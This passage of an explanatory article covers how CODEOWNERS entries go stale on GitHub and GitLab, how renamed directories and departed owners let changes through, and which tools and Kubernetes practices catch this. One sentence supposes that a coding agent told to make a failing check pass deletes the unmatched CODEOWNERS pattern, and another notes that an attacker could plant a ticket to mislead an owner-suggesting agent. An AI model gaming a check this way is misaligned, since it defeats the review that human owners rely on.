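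GitLab's documentation also says that when a protected branch requires code owner approval, "rules with zero owners are still honored". This seems to contradict the automatic approval. The most likely explanation is that GitLab uses the file for two separate checks. GitLab's *Code Owners development guidelines* describes one check that creates approval rules for merge requests and another that rejects direct pushes to the protected branch if they change a file listed in `CODEOWNERS`. The push check needs only a matching pattern, not an owner. Its error message, which a user posted in GitLab's *Merge pre-receive hook failure using CODEOWNERS*, lists the matching patterns and includes an instruction to open a merge request.

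If the line for the payments code has no valid owner, changes to that code probably still need a merge request, but GitLab approves the payments rule automatically. Any other approval rules still apply. The block on direct pushes may not cover every account, because according to GitLab's *Code Owners*, accounts with permission to push to the branch can skip the merge request. A team that relies on the block can test it with a harmless push from such an account.

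GitLab's developers have changed this behaviour for rules created by a company's security policy. *Fail closed for invalid Security Policy approval checks* proposed blocking the merge when such a rule has no eligible approver, and this became standard in version 16.2. The developers wanted to eventually do the same for all approval rules, but some customers relied on the automatic approval.

Routine account cleanup can cause this problem. In GitLab's *Approval Rules*, a customer said it automatically removes inactive users, which can leave a rule without an approver until someone corrects `CODEOWNERS`. The customer asked for an option to fall back to the team listed under `*`. That seems a sensible compromise, since a second-choice reviewer is better than none and the merge doesn't have to wait for the correction.

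If an owner still has access but never responds, their entry remains valid. Where owner approval is required, a change can't merge until that person or another owner on the same line approves it.

| What happened | GitHub | GitLab | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only owner on a line left or lost access | Assigns no owner | Approves the rule automatically | Open |
| The team has a new name or no longer exists | Assigns no owner | Approves the rule automatically | Open |
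| The team exists but has no members | Presumably waits for an approval that nobody can give | Approves the rule automatically | Closed on GitHub, open on GitLab |
| The directory moved, or new code has no specific rule | Asks the `*` team, or nobody if there is no `*` line | The same | Open, because the experts aren't asked |
| The owner has access but never answers | Waits | Waits | Closed |

Developers soon complain when a merge is blocked, but an entry that fails open and lets changes through, like OpenClaw's outdated list of protected settings, can go unnoticed. Unblocking a pull request can also make things worse if a developer deletes the unresponsive owner's name and leaves the pattern without an owner.

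### A payments directory with a new name

Suppose someone asks an agent to rename `src/payments/` to `src/billing/`. The repository has the five `CODEOWNERS` lines from the worked example, and its required reviewer rule has entries for the payments and data teams. The agent moves 60 files, corrects the imports and runs the tests, which pass, but it doesn't update `.github/CODEOWNERS`. The payments team probably reviews the move and has no reason to object, since the code does what it did before.

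After the merge, `/src/payments/` matches nothing.

| File after the move | Who had to approve changes before | Who has to approve now |
|---|---|---|
| `src/billing/charge.ts` | payments | platform |
| `src/billing/refunds.ts` | payments | platform |
| `src/billing/migrations/012.sql` | payments and data | data |

The `*` line at the top of the file now makes the platform team the owner of the payments code. GitHub gives no warning, because the old pattern is still valid and `@org/payments` still exists and has write access. The reviewer entry for `src/payments/**/*` doesn't help, because it no longer matches the payments code either.

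Two weeks later, another agent changes how the shop rounds partial refunds. GitHub asks the platform team for a review, and an engineer there sees a small change with passing tests and approves it. The payments team's only clue is that it no longer gets these review requests, which is easy to miss in a busy month.

Without the catch-all `*` line, anyone with write access could have approved the refund change. The line limits the damage but also makes the problem harder to see, because every pull request still has a required reviewer and a green tick.

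The fix is a one-line change in the same pull request as the rename:

```diff
-/src/payments/  @org/payments
+/src/billing/   @org/payments
```

The security team owns `.github/`, so it has to approve the edit. The new line then takes effect on `main` when the move does.

Somebody also has to update the path lists outside the code owner file. A local rule that stops Claude Code from editing `/src/payments/**` no longer protects anything. If the ruleset covers release branches as well as `main`, its reviewer entry should list both the old and new paths until the shop stops supporting `releases/2.1`, which still has the old directory.

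### How fast ownership changes in large organisations

*Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at Facebook, where the most suitable owner of a file, database table or configuration changes as the company reorganises and people change jobs. In one of Facebook's larger repositories, people and programs added, deleted or changed about 100,000 files a day. Most of those changes wouldn't have affected who should own a file, but nobody could check that many by hand.

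The paper also counts about 10,000 changes of owner in four months among roughly 100,000 scheduled data pipelines. Facebook was running campaigns to correct its records at the time, and several hundred pipelines changed owner on some days. The count therefore shows how much there was to correct, and the equivalent annual rate of around 30% isn't the rate at which records normally go out of date. Some of the corrected records may have been wrong for years.

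Later studies of smaller organisations show how quickly the people change. *Governing the Commons* (2024) followed eight software components at one company. Three teams worked on the code at the start and eight at the end, and the company disbanded two teams that it had formed along the way. During the study, 82 developers joined and 50 left, and the final teams had 45 developers in total, so an ownership file that listed individuals would have needed constant editing.

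A reorganisation can also leave an entry correct but no longer useful. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ownership and Contribution Alignment and Code Technical Debt* (2023) followed ten components for three years at a company with more than 20 teams. The team that had built the components split in two, and the new teams divided them up. For some components, several of the main contributors ended up outside the team that now owned them. A `CODEOWNERS` line for such a component could name a real team with write access, but a review request would still not reach the people who knew the code best.

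There is less direct evidence about `CODEOWNERS` files. Lulla and colleagues found 675 of them among GitHub's most popular repositories, and 30 (about 4%) had errors in their syntax or paths. That is a low estimate of staleness, because a file can pass a syntax check and still list a team that stopped maintaining the code two years ago. None of these studies measured the effect of coding agents.

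### Teams and automatic checks

The simplest fix is to name teams instead of individuals. SSW, a software consultancy, recommends this because companies already keep their team membership up to date. When Anna leaves, an administrator removes her from `@org/identity`, and the `CODEOWNERS` line stays correct. In the company that *Governing the Commons* studied, 50 people left but only two teams disappeared, so team names would have become outdated much less often than individual names.

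A team listed as a code owner can slowly lose all its members, or grow until it includes half the company. Changes to its membership don't appear in the repository's history. Kubernetes, a large open-source project for running software across many servers, keeps its own lists of group members in a file because the public can't audit changes to GitHub teams.

GitHub can list some of the errors. Before 2022, it ignored a line with a syntax error, or sometimes failed to load the whole file, without telling anyone. GitHub's *CODEOWNERS improvements* (2022) announced that the file's page would show such errors and that programs could fetch them. This command prints the list for the shop's repository:

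```
gh api repos/org/shop/codeowners/errors
```

The list includes owners who don't exist or lack access, so Anna's departure and the renamed team would appear in it. The renamed directory wouldn't, because that line is still valid. Pull requests don't show the errors, so somebody has to look for them. SSW advises checking after every change to the file and whenever someone leaves the team. A weekly scheduled check is more dependable, because an entry can break without any edit to the repository, such as when an administrator removes an account.

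GitLab runs similar checks when someone views the file. It first checks for syntax errors. If it finds none, it checks whether the first 200 people and groups in the file have the right access. If the file lists more than 200, a stale name near the bottom could go unreported.

To catch a renamed directory, a team needs a check that fails when a pattern matches no file. According to its entry on Ecosyste.ms, the open-source tool `codeowners-validator` includes one, along with checks for duplicate patterns and invalid owners. If the shop made this a required check on `main`, the pull request that renamed `src/payments/` couldn't merge until somebody corrected the line.

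This check also has gaps. If the agent leaves a single file behind in `src/payments/`, the pattern still matches and the check passes. It also can't detect new code that only the `*` line covers. And an agent that has to make a failing check pass may delete the unmatched pattern from `CODEOWNERS`, which is a good reason for that file to have an owner who reads the diff.

A more precise check would compare each moved file's owner before and after the move. Git can list the renames on a branch:

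```
git diff --find-renames --diff-filter=R --name-status main...HEAD
```

A short script could look up the old and new paths in `CODEOWNERS` and report that ownership of `charge.ts` will pass from the payments team to the platform team. By default, Git treats a file as renamed only if at least half of its content is unchanged, so the script would miss a file that the agent moved and rewrote in one step.

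A script could list all the files in new directories that only the `*` rule matches and post the list once a month. People can also spot a missing team in individual pull requests. While a pull request is still a draft, GitHub shows which owners it will request a review from, and many agents open their pull requests as drafts. If an agent has changed how refunds work and the payments team isn't on the list, the person who set the task can investigate before marking the pull request as ready.

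GitHub also built `cleanowners`, a tool that removes people who have left the organisation from `CODEOWNERS` files, and introduced it in *Keeping repository maintainer information accurate* (2024). It doesn't suggest replacements, though GitHub says teams can combine it with other tools that do. There are open requests on GitHub from 2024 for `cleanowners` to handle deleted teams and to warn about teams without members.

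Removing the only owner from a line stops GitHub from reporting an error, because a pattern without an owner is valid. Whoever reviews the removal should add a new owner or delete the whole line.

### How Kubernetes retires inactive approvers

None of these checks can find an owner who still has access but has stopped taking part. Kubernetes handles this with a rule about activity. Many of its directories have their own `OWNERS` file, which separately lists the people who review changes there and those who can approve them.

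Kubernetes' *OWNERS Files* defines an inactive person as someone with fewer than ten recorded contributions in the past year. The project removes inactive reviewers from the file. It moves inactive approvers to a list named `emeritus_approvers`. They can no longer approve changes, but the list keeps a record of who used to know the code, so other people can still ask them for advice. An approver who becomes active again can return if the current approvers agree.

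In one clean-up, Kubernetes announced that it would remove 146 of its 1,335 members, about 11%. A third of those 146 had been listed as owners that April. According to the announcement, inactive owners can disrupt the approval process. Under the project's guide, unresponsive reviewers and approvers are a sign that an `OWNERS` file is stale.

Although the threshold is deliberately low, an expert on one rarely changed directory might review all four of its changes in a year and still lose their place as an owner. Someone who is busy elsewhere in the project keeps theirs, even if they never look at the directory they own. Agents could make the count less useful, because work that Codex or Claude Code does through a developer's account may look like the developer's own. The shop would do better to count how many review requests each owner answered for their own paths.

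Kubernetes also advises updating `OWNERS` files at least once per release and considers a file untouched for six months a bad sign. An old file may still be accurate, but the date of its last change is an easy way to decide which files to read first.

Keeping a file in each directory also helps when a developer renames a directory, because its `OWNERS` file moves with it and the approvers stay the same. A new directory without a file takes its owners from the nearest directory above. When too many directories lack their own files, reviews pile up with the top-level directory's owners, as they would with the shop's platform team. GitHub reads only one `CODEOWNERS` file per branch, so a team that wants this arrangement would have to generate that file from smaller ones.

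### Letting an agent propose new owners

Finding a broken line is easier than deciding who should replace the name on it. Commit history is the obvious place to look for a new owner. GitLab's *Merge request approval rules*, for example, describes how GitLab suggests approvers from among the people who previously edited the changed files.

Facebook's system, Ownesty, uses more evidence. It searches the company's logs for signs that someone works with a file or table, and trains a model on past ownership decisions. The model suggests an owner and gives reasons, and a person accepts or rejects the suggestion. Ahlgren and colleagues point out that sometimes there is no good owner to suggest, because the best candidates have just left the company.

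Coding agents make commit history weaker evidence of who understands the code. If an engineer on the web team has Claude Code rewrite half of `src/billing/`, the history shows that engineer as the main author, although they may never have read the code closely. Based on commits, the suggested owner of the billing code would then be the web engineer. Reviews, incident reports and on-call records are probably better evidence.

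*Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that works out who owns a company's servers, databases and other cloud resources from tickets, code history and audit logs. If a program created a resource, the system looks for the people behind the program, such as the author of the commit that started it. It never names a service account as an owner, which is a good rule for agent-written code too.

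The researchers tested the system on 100 resources in one organisation and gave more weight to people with stronger ties to a resource. The system scored 92.1% for recall, the share of known owners it found, and 86.6% for precision, the share of its answer that was right. Claude Code, with no preparation for that organisation, scored 54.8% for recall and 77.4% for precision. The recall figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted only owners that at least one of the two systems had found.

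These results are good enough for an agent to draft an update but not to merge it. A wrong name in a `CODEOWNERS` file can do more harm than a missing one. If the agent lists the payments team and mistakenly adds the web engineer, that engineer can approve every later payments change without anyone from the team. Precision therefore matters more than recall here, and the system scored lower on precision.

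The records can also mislead an agent in ways a colleague would notice. They don't show that the company will merge two teams next month, or that the person with the most reviews has asked to hand the work over. An attacker could plant a ticket naming an account friendly to them as the new payments lead. Somebody also has to agree to be the owner. At Facebook, people rejected ownership suggestions, passed them to someone else or escalated them, and those decisions didn't depend only on facts in the logs.

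The shop could treat the two kinds of update differently. When an agent moves a directory, it should update the path in the same pull request and keep the same team, which a reviewer can check in seconds. To propose a new owner, it should open a separate pull request that gives its evidence for each name. The security team has to approve both kinds of update but may not know who understands refunds, so it should approve a change of owner only after the old and new teams have agreed in the comments.
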